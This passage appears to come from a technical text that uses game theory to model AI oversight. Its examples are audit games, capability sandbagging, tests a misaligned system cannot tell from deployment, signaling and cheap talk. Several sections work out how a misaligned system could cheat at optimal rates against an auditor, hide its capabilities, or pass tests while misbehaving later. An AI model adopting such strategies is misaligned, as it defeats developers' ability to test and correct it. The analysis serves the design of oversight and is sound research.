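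| Game stops at | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Move 1 (Ann)** | 2 | 1 |
| **Move 2 (Bob)** | 1 | 4 |
| **Move 3 (Ann)** | 4 | 3 |
| **Move 4 (Bob)** | 3 | 6 |
| **Move 5 (Ann)** | 6 | 5 |
| **Move 6 (Bob)** | 5 | 8 |
| **Nobody stops** | 8 | 7 |

At move 6, Bob stops because he prefers 8 to 7. Ann therefore stops at move 5 to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so Ann stops immediately and the players get 2 and 1, although both would get far more if nobody stopped.

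Suppose Ann continues at move 1. Bob's reason to stop at move 2 is that a rational Ann would stop at move 3, but a rational Ann should already have stopped at move 1. If Bob now thinks Ann will continue at move 3 with probability p, stopping gives him 4, and continuing gives him an expected payoff of at least 3(1 − p) + 6p, because he can stop at move 4. Continuing is better if p is greater than 1/3. Ann may anticipate this. By a similar calculation, continuing at move 1 is better for her if she thinks Bob will continue with a probability above 1/3, so her first move may have been rational.

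Selten had found a similar difficulty in a game about a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to enter the market. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, each gets 2 if the chain cooperates and 0 if the chain starts a price war. In the last town, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it cooperates. By backward induction, it cooperates in every town, all 20 rivals enter, and the chain earns 40. If it fought the first five rivals and this deterred the rest, it would earn 75. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the gap between plausible behavior and game-theoretic reasoning a "disturbing disagreement". By backward induction, the sixth rival should enter as if the five price wars had not happened. If a developer has already shut down five cheating AI systems, at a loss each time,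 the next system likewise has to decide whether to disregard those shutdowns when choosing whether to cheat.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is to treat any unexpected move as an isolated mistake, as Selten's independent trembles do. Bob then has no reason to expect another mistake at move 3, so he should stop. Wolitzky contrasts this approach with *forward induction*, which treats an unexpected move as deliberate whenever possible. Suppose Ann can take a payoff of 2 or play a further game in which one of her actions could give her 4 and the other at most 1. If she turns down the 2, Bob should infer that she is aiming for the 4. Both interpretations are coherent, and the payoffs alone do not determine which is right.

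Another reply is that the objection changes the assumptions. Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, leads to the backward-induction outcome. If Ann continues, these assumptions were false, so the theorem does not apply. But the theorem requires players to be rational even at points they know they will not reach. The economist Ken Binmore objected that rational players might not keep to backward induction after a deviation, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction.

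Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems can both be correct because they interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Roughly, Aumann's players keep their beliefs about what others will do later, while Stalnaker's may revise them. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, showed that the argument requires only that each player know the players will be rational at later decisions. They need not believe that earlier decisions were rational. A past mistake therefore doesn't logically undermine the argument, but Bob must remain confident that Ann will choose rationally later, even if she has just made a mistake.

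Aumann (1998) analyzes the centipede game without assuming anything about what players would do at points they never reach. He assumes only that, at the start, it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally at every point they do reach. If move 5 were the latest move the game could reach under this assumption, Bob would know at move 4 that continuing would give him 5 and stopping would give him 6, so he would stop and the game would never reach move 5. The same argument rules out every move after the first, so the first player stops immediately. Aumann notes that this weaker assumption does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information.

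Common knowledge is a demanding assumption that real players often don't meet. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes experiments in which people mostly continued when the total payoff grew with each move, and stopped later in longer games. When the total was constant, they mostly stopped at the first opportunity.

Rosenthal's solution was to keep working backward through the tree but assign a probability to every later choice, including mistakes. In one example, players are more likely to make a mistake when they lose less by it. The last player continues with probability 10%, the one before with probability 22%, and the one before that with probability of about 36%. The probability rises to 100% before the backward calculation reaches the first move, so the players continue at the start even though mistakes near the end are fairly unlikely. Under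 the same approach, the chain store can deter most of its rivals.

Small doubts can accumulate in long games, but doubt can also matter in short games if the stakes are uneven. Rosenthal asked people to choose between a certain sum and a gamble on another player, who could either give them $1 million and receive $1, or leave both with nothing. Most would have accepted less than $1 million to avoid relying on the other player, even when told that this player was very sensible. In the shutdown game, if the system loses 99 from a shutdown instead of 4, cheating is worth (1 − s) − 99s = 1 − 100s, where s is the probability it assigns to the developer carrying out its threat. The system then does better to comply if s is above 1%, even though the threat is not credible, since a developer that maximizes its payoff would never carry it out.

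## Bayesian games and sequential equilibrium

In the audit game, the auditor knows that the system gains by cheating undetected. A real auditor may not know this, because the system could be aligned and gain nothing from cheating. A game has *incomplete information* when players are unsure of each other's payoffs, options or information. Such games are hard to analyze directly. The auditor's best choice depends on its beliefs about the system's payoffs, the system's best choice depends on its beliefs about the auditor's beliefs, and so on without end.

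Harsanyi found a way around this problem in a three-part paper of 1967 and 1968. Each player has a *type*, which stands for all its private information. At the start of the game, chance draws the types from a probability distribution that every player knows, called the *common prior*, and each player sees only its own type. Uncertainty about another player's payoffs then becomes uncertainty about an earlier move by chance, which an information set can represent. In such a *Bayesian game*, a strategy assigns an action to each type the player might have.

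A type can include more than preferences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, give an AI system's type four parts: the actions it can carry out, its payoffs, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how informative its later observations will be. They assume that a more capable system can pass for a less capable one by underperforming, but not the reverse. A good test result then proves that a system has a capability, but a system with a poor result may have it too.

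### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every type of every player maximizes its expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and what its own type implies about theirs. Write θᵢ for player i's type and θ₋ᵢ for the types of the others. After learning θᵢ, player i uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) from the common prior. The action that i's strategy assigns to θᵢ must maximize

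Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

over the available actions aᵢ, where the sum runs over all the types the others could have. If every type has a positive prior probability, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which chance moves first.

Suppose the system in the audit game is misaligned with probability π. The misaligned type has the same payoffs as before, with a penalty of 4. The aligned type gets 0 from complying and −1 from cheating, whether or not the auditor inspects, so it always complies. The auditor cannot tell the types apart. If the misaligned type cheats with probability q, the auditor expects cheating on a fraction πq of jobs. Its expected payoff is then −4πq from not inspecting and −1 from inspecting, so it is indifferent when πq = 1/4.

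If π is above 1/4, the misaligned type cheats with probability 1/(4π), and the auditor inspects a fifth of the jobs, which makes the misaligned type indifferent between cheating and not cheating. If π is below 1/4, the misaligned type always cheats and the auditor never inspects, because cheating is still too rare to justify the cost of inspection.

| Probability of misalignment | 100% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
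|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned type cheats** | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **Jobs with cheating** | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| **Jobs inspected** | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Jobs with undetected cheating** | 20% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| **Auditor's expected payoff** | −1 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.4 |

Reducing the share of misaligned systems from 100% to 50% does not change the amount of cheating, because the remaining misaligned systems cheat twice as often. When the share is 24%, undetected cheating is more common than when every system is misaligned, because the auditor has stopped inspecting. As with the penalty, these comparisons assume that both sides have fully adjusted to the change.

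A misaligned system knows its own type, but its strategy must also specify what an aligned system would do, because the auditor's response has to account for both possibilities and the misaligned system's best choice depends on that response.

An auditor can also learn about the type from what it observes. At π = 1/2, the aligned type always complies and the misaligned type complies half the time, so an inspection that finds compliance lowers the probability of misalignment from 1/2 to 1/3. But Bayes' rule does not define the updated probability if the auditor observes something that has probability zero under the players' strategies, such as cheating when neither type ever cheats.

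### A threat that subgame perfection allows

Subgame perfection gives little guidance about such events, as the example of small and large cheats showed. In the following game, player 2 likewise learns whether player 1 stopped, but not which way player 1 went.

```
Player 1
 |
 |-- stop                      1, 3
 |
 |-- left ----> Player 2
 |                |-- l        2, 1
 |                |-- r        0, 0
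 |
 |-- right ---> Player 2
                  |-- l        0, 2
                  |-- r        0, 1
```

Suppose player 2 plans to choose r. Player 1 gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going left or right, so it stops. Player 2 then gets 3 regardless of its plan. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is subgame perfect because the only subgame is the whole game.

But player 2 would never want to carry out the plan. If player 2 thinks that player 1 went left with probability μ, then l is worth μ + 2(1 − μ) = 2 − μ and r is worth 1 − μ. Choosing l is better by 1 for every μ. If player 1 expects l, it goes left for a payoff of 2 instead of stopping.

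In most games, however, the best choice depends on the player's beliefs, so a solution concept has to specify which beliefs are reasonable.

### Assessments and consistency

David Kreps and Robert Wilson made beliefs part of the equilibrium in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). A *belief system* assigns to each information set a probability distribution over the points in it. An *assessment* is a strategy profile together with a belief system. It is *sequentially rational* if, at every information set, the player who moves there maximizes its expected payoff from then on, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. This requirement also applies at information sets that the players never reach, so it excludes the plan to choose r.

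The beliefs must also be tied to the strategies. If the players reach an information set h with positive probability, Bayes' rule gives each point x in it the probability P(x)/P(h), where P denotes the probability of reaching a point or set. Off the equilibrium path, P(h) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Kreps and Wilson therefore considered *completely mixed* strategies, which give every action a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule applies at every information set. An assessment is *consistent* if some sequence of completely mixed strategy profiles converges to its strategies while the beliefs calculated from that sequence converge to its beliefs. A *sequential equilibrium* is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational.

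Suppose player 1 intends to stop, but goes left by mistake with probability ε and right with probability 3ε. If player 2 gets to move, its belief μ that player 1 went left is then ε/(4ε) = 1/4, and it stays at 1/4 as ε shrinks to zero. Other ratios give other beliefs, so any value of μ from 0 to 1 is consistent with a plan to stop. Sequential equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal only in the limit, while trembling-hand perfect equilibrium also requires them to be optimal when mistakes still have positive probability. Wolitzky notes that the two concepts give the same outcomes for almost all payoffs.

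Consistency restricts beliefs more when several mistakes are involved. It assumes that mistakes at different information sets are independent, as in Selten's concept, and that all players derive their beliefs from the same sequence of mistakes. Wolitzky calls both assumptions restrictive. Independence is especially doubtful for copies of one AI model, which are likely to make mistakes in the same circumstances. An auditor who unexpectedly catches one copy cheating has reason to suspect the others, but consistency rules out that inference if the analyst treats the copies as separate players with no shared type.

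Sequential equilibrium also depends on details of the tree that may seem irrelevant. Suppose the payoffs change so that player 1 gets 2 from stopping, 3 from left followed by l, 1 from left followed by r, and 0 from going right. Player 2 gets 1 for choosing l after left or r after right, and otherwise 0. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 stops because player 2 would choose r, believing that a player who failed to stop had probably gone right. In a second tree, player 1 makes the same choice in two steps, first deciding whether to continue and then which way to go. At the second step, left is better than right whatever player 2 does, so player 2 must expect left even if the decision to continue was a mistake. Player 2 therefore chooses l, and player 1 continues and gets 3. The available outcomes and player 2's information are the same in both trees, but stopping is a sequential equilibrium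 outcome only in the first.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Many applications instead use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a name that covers several definitions. The most permissive, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires sequential rationality but requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only at information sets that the players reach with positive probability. Beliefs at all other information sets are unrestricted, so Wolitzky warns that a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium may not be subgame perfect.

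For example, suppose a developer first decides whether to release the system in the original audit game. Without a release, everyone gets 0. With one, the developer gets 1 if the auditor doesn't inspect and −1 if it does. In one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the developer doesn't release the system because the auditor would always inspect. The auditor would inspect because it believes the system would have cheated, although the system's strategy is to comply. Bayes' rule allows this mismatch because the auditor never moves in this equilibrium. But the only Nash equilibrium of the subgame after a release has an inspection rate of 20%. A release is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the developer, so subgame perfection predicts a release. Consistency predicts the same because it requires the auditor's belief to match the system's strategy.

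Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows what Wolitzky calls "signaling what you don't know". Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its system is misaligned, and the prior probability that it is misaligned is 10%. If the developer unexpectedly asks for an early review, this concept allows the regulator to become certain that the system is misaligned. In a sequential equilibrium, the regulator's probability stays at 10%, because the developer's mistakes cannot depend on something it doesn't know.

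Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proposed a stronger definition that avoids these problems, but it applies only to games in which players observe all past actions and only the types are hidden. It is equivalent to sequential equilibrium if the game has two stages or each player has at most two types. Other versions lie between the weak definition and sequential equilibrium in strength, so a claim that some behavior is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium is incomplete without the version. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and sequential equilibria are always subgame perfect, but the concept is defined only for games with finitely many actions. An analyst who lets the auditor choose any inspection rate between 0 and 1 as a visible action therefore needs some version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

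Even sequential equilibrium doesn't determine which type made an unexpected move. If both aligned and misaligned systems comply in equilibrium, an auditor who finds cheating can attribute it to either type, because the concept allows either one to be far more likely to cheat by mistake. This freedom in choosing beliefs matters most in signaling games, for which game theorists have proposed further restrictions.

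### Disagreement about the game

With a common prior, players' beliefs can differ only because they have received different private information. An AI system that misunderstands its situation doesn't fit this description. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to cover such cases.

In one example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports its capabilities as high or low. A human sees both the true level and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 from deploying a truthful system, −5 from deploying an untruthful one and 0 from not deploying. The human therefore deploys the system only if it is truthful, so the system's best response is to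 tell the truth.

But the system believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only the report. It thinks the human gets 1 from deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 from deploying one with high capabilities. In one equilibrium of this imagined game, the system always reports low capabilities, and the human deploys it only after such a report, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. A highly capable system therefore hides its capabilities, and the human notices and doesn't deploy it. Their combined behavior is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

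Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with two *subjective* diagrams. Each contains a game and specifies which diagram each player believes to be correct. In the true diagram, H, the human believes H and the system believes A. In diagram A, both believe A. These two diagrams determine the players' beliefs of every order. For example, the system believes that the human believes that the system believes A.

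No common prior can produce these beliefs. If one existed, the prior probability of each diagram would equal the average probability that a player assigns to it across both diagrams, weighted by the prior. The system is certain of A in both diagrams, so p(A) = p(H) + p(A), which means p(H) = 0. But the human is certain of H in the true diagram, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at 0.

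Nash equilibria still exist in such models if they are finite and the players have perfect recall, but some are hard to justify. Because the human is certain that A is wrong, Nash equilibrium allows the human any plan for A, such as deploying the system at random. Always reporting low capabilities is then a best response for the system, but only because its report doesn't affect what the human does. But the system believes that the human accepts A, so it should expect the human to act sensibly in A.

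Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a *recursive best response*, which starts from the deepest belief and works outward. Suppose the system thinks the human expects a truthful report. In the game the system imagines, the human deploys it only after a report of low capabilities, so the system always reports low. The real human anticipates this, checks the true level and deploys the system only if the report is truthful. This prediction depends on the starting belief. If the system thought the human expected every report to be false, it would expect the human to deploy it only after a report of high capabilities, so it would always report high.

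Bergemann and colleagues make a weaker assumption than a common prior. Their designer and AI system can disagree about how likely each state of the world is, as long as the system doesn't rule out anything the designer considers possible. If the state includes which game the players are in, the evaluation example violates even this condition. With several AI agents, they give each agent a type that contains a complete hierarchy of beliefs about the others. They treat this as a benchmark, since present systems may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

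Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) avoids assigning probabilities to the types by comparing the best and worst cases for a designer who doesn't know whether an AI adviser is aligned. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and the designer gets 1 for each correct treatment and −1 for each unnecessary one. Without advice, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The AI receives an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and an aligned AI reports this, so the designer gets 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but a misaligned AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment. This agrees with the known total of 40%, so the designer treats that whole group and gets −0.6. Designers must still decide how much weight to give each case, but they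 can limit the damage by restricting what the AI sees. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates only 1% of patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1%.

### Testing a system that cannot remember

AI testing may also violate the assumption of perfect recall, sometimes by design. A misaligned system that knows when it is being tested can behave well until deployment. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens if the system cannot remember earlier tests or distinguish a test from real use.

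In a simple numerical version of their model, a deployed system takes either a good or a bad action. The developer gets 1 from the good action and −1 from the bad one. An aligned system has the same payoffs, and a misaligned system has the opposite ones. Without deployment, both the developer and the system get 0. If the probability of misalignment is 0.6, deploying an untested system is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the developer, who therefore doesn't deploy it. A test that the system can recognize doesn't help, because both types pass.

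Now suppose the system cannot tell the test from deployment, and the developer deploys it only if it takes the good action in the test. Both decisions belong to one information set, so a misaligned system must take the good action with the same probability p in each. It passes with probability p and then gets an average of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p in deployment, so its expected payoff is p(1 − 2p). This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 1/8. The system therefore does best by randomizing, since always taking the good action would give −1 and always taking the bad one would give 0.

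The misaligned system therefore fails the test three quarters of the time, and the developer's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.325. If the system must pass four tests, p rises to 0.4, but the chance of passing all four falls to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The developer's expected payoff is then about 0.397, close to the 0.4 it would get if it knew the system's type.

The usual definition of beliefs doesn't work here because the same play of the game can pass through the information set twice. With one test, the misaligned system is certain to reach the test and reaches deployment with probability 1/4, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. One solution is to weight each point by how often the system reaches it, which gives a probability of (1/4)/(5/4) = 1/5 that the system is currently in deployment. Another is to treat each decision within a given play as equally likely to be the current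 one, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The choice affects whether the system follows its own plan. Suppose it considers changing its current action while keeping p = 1/4 for any other decision. If the probability is 1/5, the good action is worth 4/5 × 1/2 − 1/5 = 1/5 and so is the bad action, so the system has no reason to depart from the plan. If the probability is 1/8, the good action is worth 5/16 and the bad action only 1/8, so the system would abandon the plan it had judged best in advance. Chen and colleagues assume that the system combines beliefs and choices in a way that avoids this conflict.

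Games without perfect recall may have no Nash or sequential equilibrium in behavioral strategies. *Multiselves equilibrium* can be used instead. It treats each decision as if a separate self made it, taking the other selves' choices as given. Such equilibria always exist in finite games, but some can be poor plans. For example, if a system must pass two tests, always taking the bad action is an equilibrium, because switching to the good action in one test isn't enough to pass both. Yet the system would do better by taking the good action a third of the time.

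Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of their 61 test problems. They therefore look mainly for plans that the system cannot improve by changing one decision at a time.

A developer could also create uncertainty for a system with perfect recall by randomizing the number of tests. Chen and colleagues show that this works if the developer can commit to the procedure in advance, but that otherwise no perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the developer more than it would get without testing. At the last point where deployment is possible, a misaligned system knows that the task is real and takes the bad action. The developer would deploy it there only if earlier good behavior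 had made misalignment less likely, which backward induction rules out. With imperfect recall, the developer in the example doesn't need to commit in advance, because one passed test lowers the probability of misalignment from 60% to about 27%, which makes deployment worthwhile.

The tests must also be realistic enough, and the developer must be able to recognize bad actions in them. Chen and colleagues find that enough tests still expose almost every misaligned system even when the system sees some clues about its situation, as long as every clue it could see in deployment has at least some minimum probability of appearing in each test. But if the system can reliably tell tests from deployment, the two decisions no longer share an information set. Good behavior in tests may then reveal little about behavior in deployment, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should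 Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

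## Signaling games as models of honest and deceptive AI behavior

When an AI system behaves well in a test, its developer wants to know whether a misaligned system would have behaved the same way. Game theorists model such problems as *signaling games*. In these games, a *sender* has a type drawn at random from a known prior distribution. The sender sees its type and chooses a signal. A *receiver* then sees the signal, but not the type, and chooses an action. Both players' payoffs can depend on the type, the signal and the action.

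*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives the usual classification of equilibria. In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a signal that no other type sends, so the signal reveals the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. Every other equilibrium is *partly separating*.

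### The hiring game

In the hiring game of Hammond and colleagues, the worker is the sender, the choice of whether to attend university is the signal, and the firm's hiring algorithm is the receiver. In the version solved here, the worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Attending university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and teaches nothing the firm values. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, −2 from hiring a lazy one, −1 from rejecting a hard-working one and 0 from rejecting a lazy one.

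If the firm thinks a worker is hard-working with probability μ, hiring is worth 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 and rejecting is worth −μ. The firm therefore hires if μ is above 1/3 and is indifferent at 1/3.

Let a be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and b the probability that it hires a non-graduate. University is worth 5(a − b) to the worker before costs, so hard-working workers go if a − b is above 1/5 and lazy ones go if it is above 2/5. We can find all the equilibria by checking the possible values of a − b.

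If a − b is below 1/5, nobody gets a degree. A non-graduate is then hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires every non-graduate. Its plan for graduates can be anything, because people who are certain to be hired without a degree gain nothing by getting one.

If a − b is exactly 1/5, lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones are indifferent. Some hard-working workers must go, because if none did, b would be 1 and a would have to be 6/5, which is impossible. Every graduate is then hard-working, so a = 1 and b = 4/5. The firm hires only some non-graduates, so it must be indifferent about hiring them, which requires μ = 1/3. If hard-working workers go with probability x, a non-graduate is hard-working with probability (1 − x)/(2 − x), which equals 1/3 when x = 1/2.

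If a − b is between 1/5 and 2/5, only hard-working workers graduate. But the firm would then hire all graduates and no one else, so a − b would equal 1, which is outside that range. This rules out a separating equilibrium.

If a − b is 2/5 or more, all hard-working workers go, and the firm hires every graduate because at least half of them are hard-working. If any lazy workers stayed away, the firm would reject all non-graduates, knowing they were lazy, so those workers would do better to go. So everyone goes, which requires b to be at most 3/5.

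| | Nobody goes | Hard-working go half the time | Everyone goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graduates hired** | Any share | 100% | 100% |
| **Non-graduates hired** | 100% | 80% | 60% or less |
| **Hard-working worker's payoff** | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Lazy worker's payoff** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Worker's expected payoff** | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Firm's expected payoff** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The firm would also get 0.5 by hiring everyone without looking at their education. University lowers the workers' payoffs in two of the three outcomes and doesn't help the firm in any of them.

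### The cost of imitation

There is no separating equilibrium because a lazy worker gains by imitating a hard-working one. If the firm hired only graduates, a lazy worker would get 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university and 0 by staying away. If university instead reduced the lazy worker's payoff by 6, imitation would yield −1, and there would be a separating equilibrium. Hard-working workers would go and get 4, lazy ones would stay away and get 0, and the firm's expected payoff would rise to 1.5.

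A high cost alone doesn't separate the types, because if university cost both of them 6, neither would go. Separation requires a signal that costs the lazy type at least as much as the job is worth and costs the hard-working type no more than that. Even such a signal doesn't guarantee separation. If university costs the lazy type 6, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody goes and the firm hires everyone.

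Technology can remove the difference in costs. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models workers who signal through the quality of what they produce. The weaker type can use AI to lower the cost of producing it, which leads to a pooling equilibrium under some conditions. Similarly, separation in the hiring game would end if an AI tool did a lazy student's coursework and cut the student's cost of university from 6 to 2.

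### Beliefs after unused signals

When everyone goes to university, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the firm should believe about a worker who doesn't go. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion* in 1987 to restrict such beliefs. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, describes it in two steps. The analyst first finds the types that could do at least as well by sending the unused signal as they do in the equilibrium, given the most favorable response that any belief could justify. The receiver must then believe that the signal came from one of these types. The equilibrium fails if one of them would do better by sending the signal than in the equilibrium, even under the least favorable such belief.

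The *D1 criterion* is stricter. If every response that makes one type at least willing to deviate would make another type strictly better off by deviating, the receiver must assign probability zero to the first type.

All three outcomes of the hiring game survive both criteria:

- **Nobody goes.** University is the unused signal. Both types already get 5 and could get at most 4 or 3 by going, so neither criterion restricts the firm's beliefs.
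- **Hard-working workers go half the time.** Both signals occur, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.
- **Everyone goes.** Either type would gain by staying away if the firm then hired it for certain. The intuitive criterion therefore lets the firm believe that a non-graduate is lazy and reject the worker. D1 requires that belief, because a lazy worker gains if the firm hires non-graduates with probability above 3/5, while a hard-working one needs a probability above 4/5. The outcome survives, but only with a firm that rejects all non-graduates.

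The criteria rule out more equilibria when hard-working workers are rare. If only a quarter of workers are hard-working, there is an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm would reject any worker, even a graduate. The intuitive criterion excludes this equilibrium when university costs lazy workers 6. A lazy worker could not gain from a degree, so the firm must conclude that any graduate is hard-working and hire them.

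When the cost is 2, a lazy worker could also gain from a degree, so the equilibrium in which nobody gets one passes the intuitive criterion. It fails D1, because a hard-working worker gains from a degree if the firm hires graduates with probability above 1/5, while a lazy worker gains only if that probability is above 2/5. In the equilibrium that remains, all the hard-working workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university. A graduate is then hard-working with probability 1/3, and the firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else.

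Cho and Kreps also printed an objection by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Zeng illustrates it with workers whose productivity is 1 or 2 and firms that pay each worker's expected productivity. Education costs the less productive type twice as much. If only 1% of workers are of that type and no one gets any education, everyone earns 1.99. Now consider a small amount of education that costs the less productive type 0.015 and the other 0.0075. If it raised the wage to 2, only the more productive type would gain from it. The intuitive criterion then requires firms to pay 2 to workers with that education, so the pooling equilibrium fails. In the only outcome that survives, the more productive workers get 1.5 after the cost of their education and the others get 1, so everyone is worse off.

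Stiglitz argued that firms would also have to change their beliefs about uneducated workers. If all the productive workers got the small amount of education, firms would pay only 1 to anyone without it. The less productive workers would then get it too, and education would no longer show which workers were productive. Zeng therefore compares whole equilibria instead of isolated deviations, and in this example selects the one without education.

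### Good behavior in tests as a signal

The hiring game can also model AI testing. The worker becomes an AI system, and the employer becomes its developer. The hard-working type is an aligned system and the lazy type is a misaligned one. Going to university corresponds to behaving well in a test, and getting the job corresponds to being deployed. The test result tells the developer something about the system's type only if the two types pass with different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is misaligned by the probability that a misaligned system passes, divided by the probability that an aligned system passes.

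Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a developer thinks a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests and plans to use the assistant 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1% of cases, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognizes the tests and loses nothing by writing secure code in them will pass them all, so a clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%.

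A test is informative when behaving well in it requires a greater sacrifice from a misaligned system than from an aligned one, and the difference is large enough to affect whether the system passes. Tests that the system can't distinguish from real use have this property, because a misaligned system that behaves well may be giving up a real opportunity to misbehave. A test that only demands effort may not have it, because if both types need the same effort to pass, a pass could show ability or persistence without showing alignment.

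Imitation doesn't require deliberate reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly, but checked for this only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others. Selection favored organisms that passed the checks, much as a strategic sender would choose to pass them.

The type is the weakest part of this mapping. A worker's temperament exists before the hiring game begins, but an AI system may act on different goals in different contexts, and a developer who retrains it after a failed test may change its type. The payoffs are also assumptions. No one observes how much a misaligned system loses by behaving well, although in the hiring game the difference between 2 and 6 decides whether separation is possible. There is also no known population of aligned and misaligned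 systems from which to estimate the prior. In the hiring game, the firm could hire everyone when the prior was 1/2 but rejected most applicants when it was 1/4.

Training may also fail to produce the predicted equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues ran four learning algorithms on small signaling games. All four reliably reached a separating equilibrium when it was the only equilibrium and was *strict*, meaning that each player would do worse by changing any choice. When the only equilibrium was partly separating, three of the algorithms, including the common reinforcement learning method PPO, failed to converge, and the fourth converged in only some runs. An equilibrium in which misaligned systems pass two thirds of the time may therefore poorly predict what training produces.

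### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement such as "I am aligned" *cheap talk*, because making it does not in itself change the speaker's payoff. If the same were true of the signals in the hiring game, both types of worker would choose whichever message gave the best chance of a job. Every message that workers sent in equilibrium would then give the same chance, so the messages could not help the firm tell the types apart in any useful way.

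Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium exists even when both players want the receiver to know the truth. Zeng points out that the standard refinements can't exclude it. They restrict what the receiver may believe after an unused message, but a babbling sender can choose at random among all the possible messages, which leaves none unused.

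More informative equilibria are possible if the players' interests partly coincide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this case in 1982. For example, suppose an AI adviser knows what share ω of a budget a project needs, and ω is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The user wants to allocate exactly ω, while the adviser wants the user to allocate ω + b. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the actual allocation and the one that player wants.

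If b is positive, complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, the adviser would report ω + b. If the user subtracted b from each report, the adviser would add 2b. But the adviser can credibly communicate a range. With b = 0.12, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says only whether ω is below or above 0.26, and the user allocates 0.13 or 0.63, the midpoint of the reported range. If ω is 0.26, the adviser wants an allocation of 0.38, halfway between the two. Below 0.26 the adviser prefers the lower allocation, and above it the higher one, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

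The same calculation at each boundary shows that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length ℓ, N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. So N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This allows at most seven ranges when b = 0.01 and at most two when b = 0.12. When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

This vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss equals the user's plus b². With b = 0.12, the adviser loses about 0.050 when it reports one of two ranges and 0.098 when it babbles, but would lose only 0.014 if the user always learned ω. Before seeing ω, it would prefer to be an adviser whose reports the user could trust, but it would exploit that trust once it knew ω.

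### Reports that the receiver can partly check

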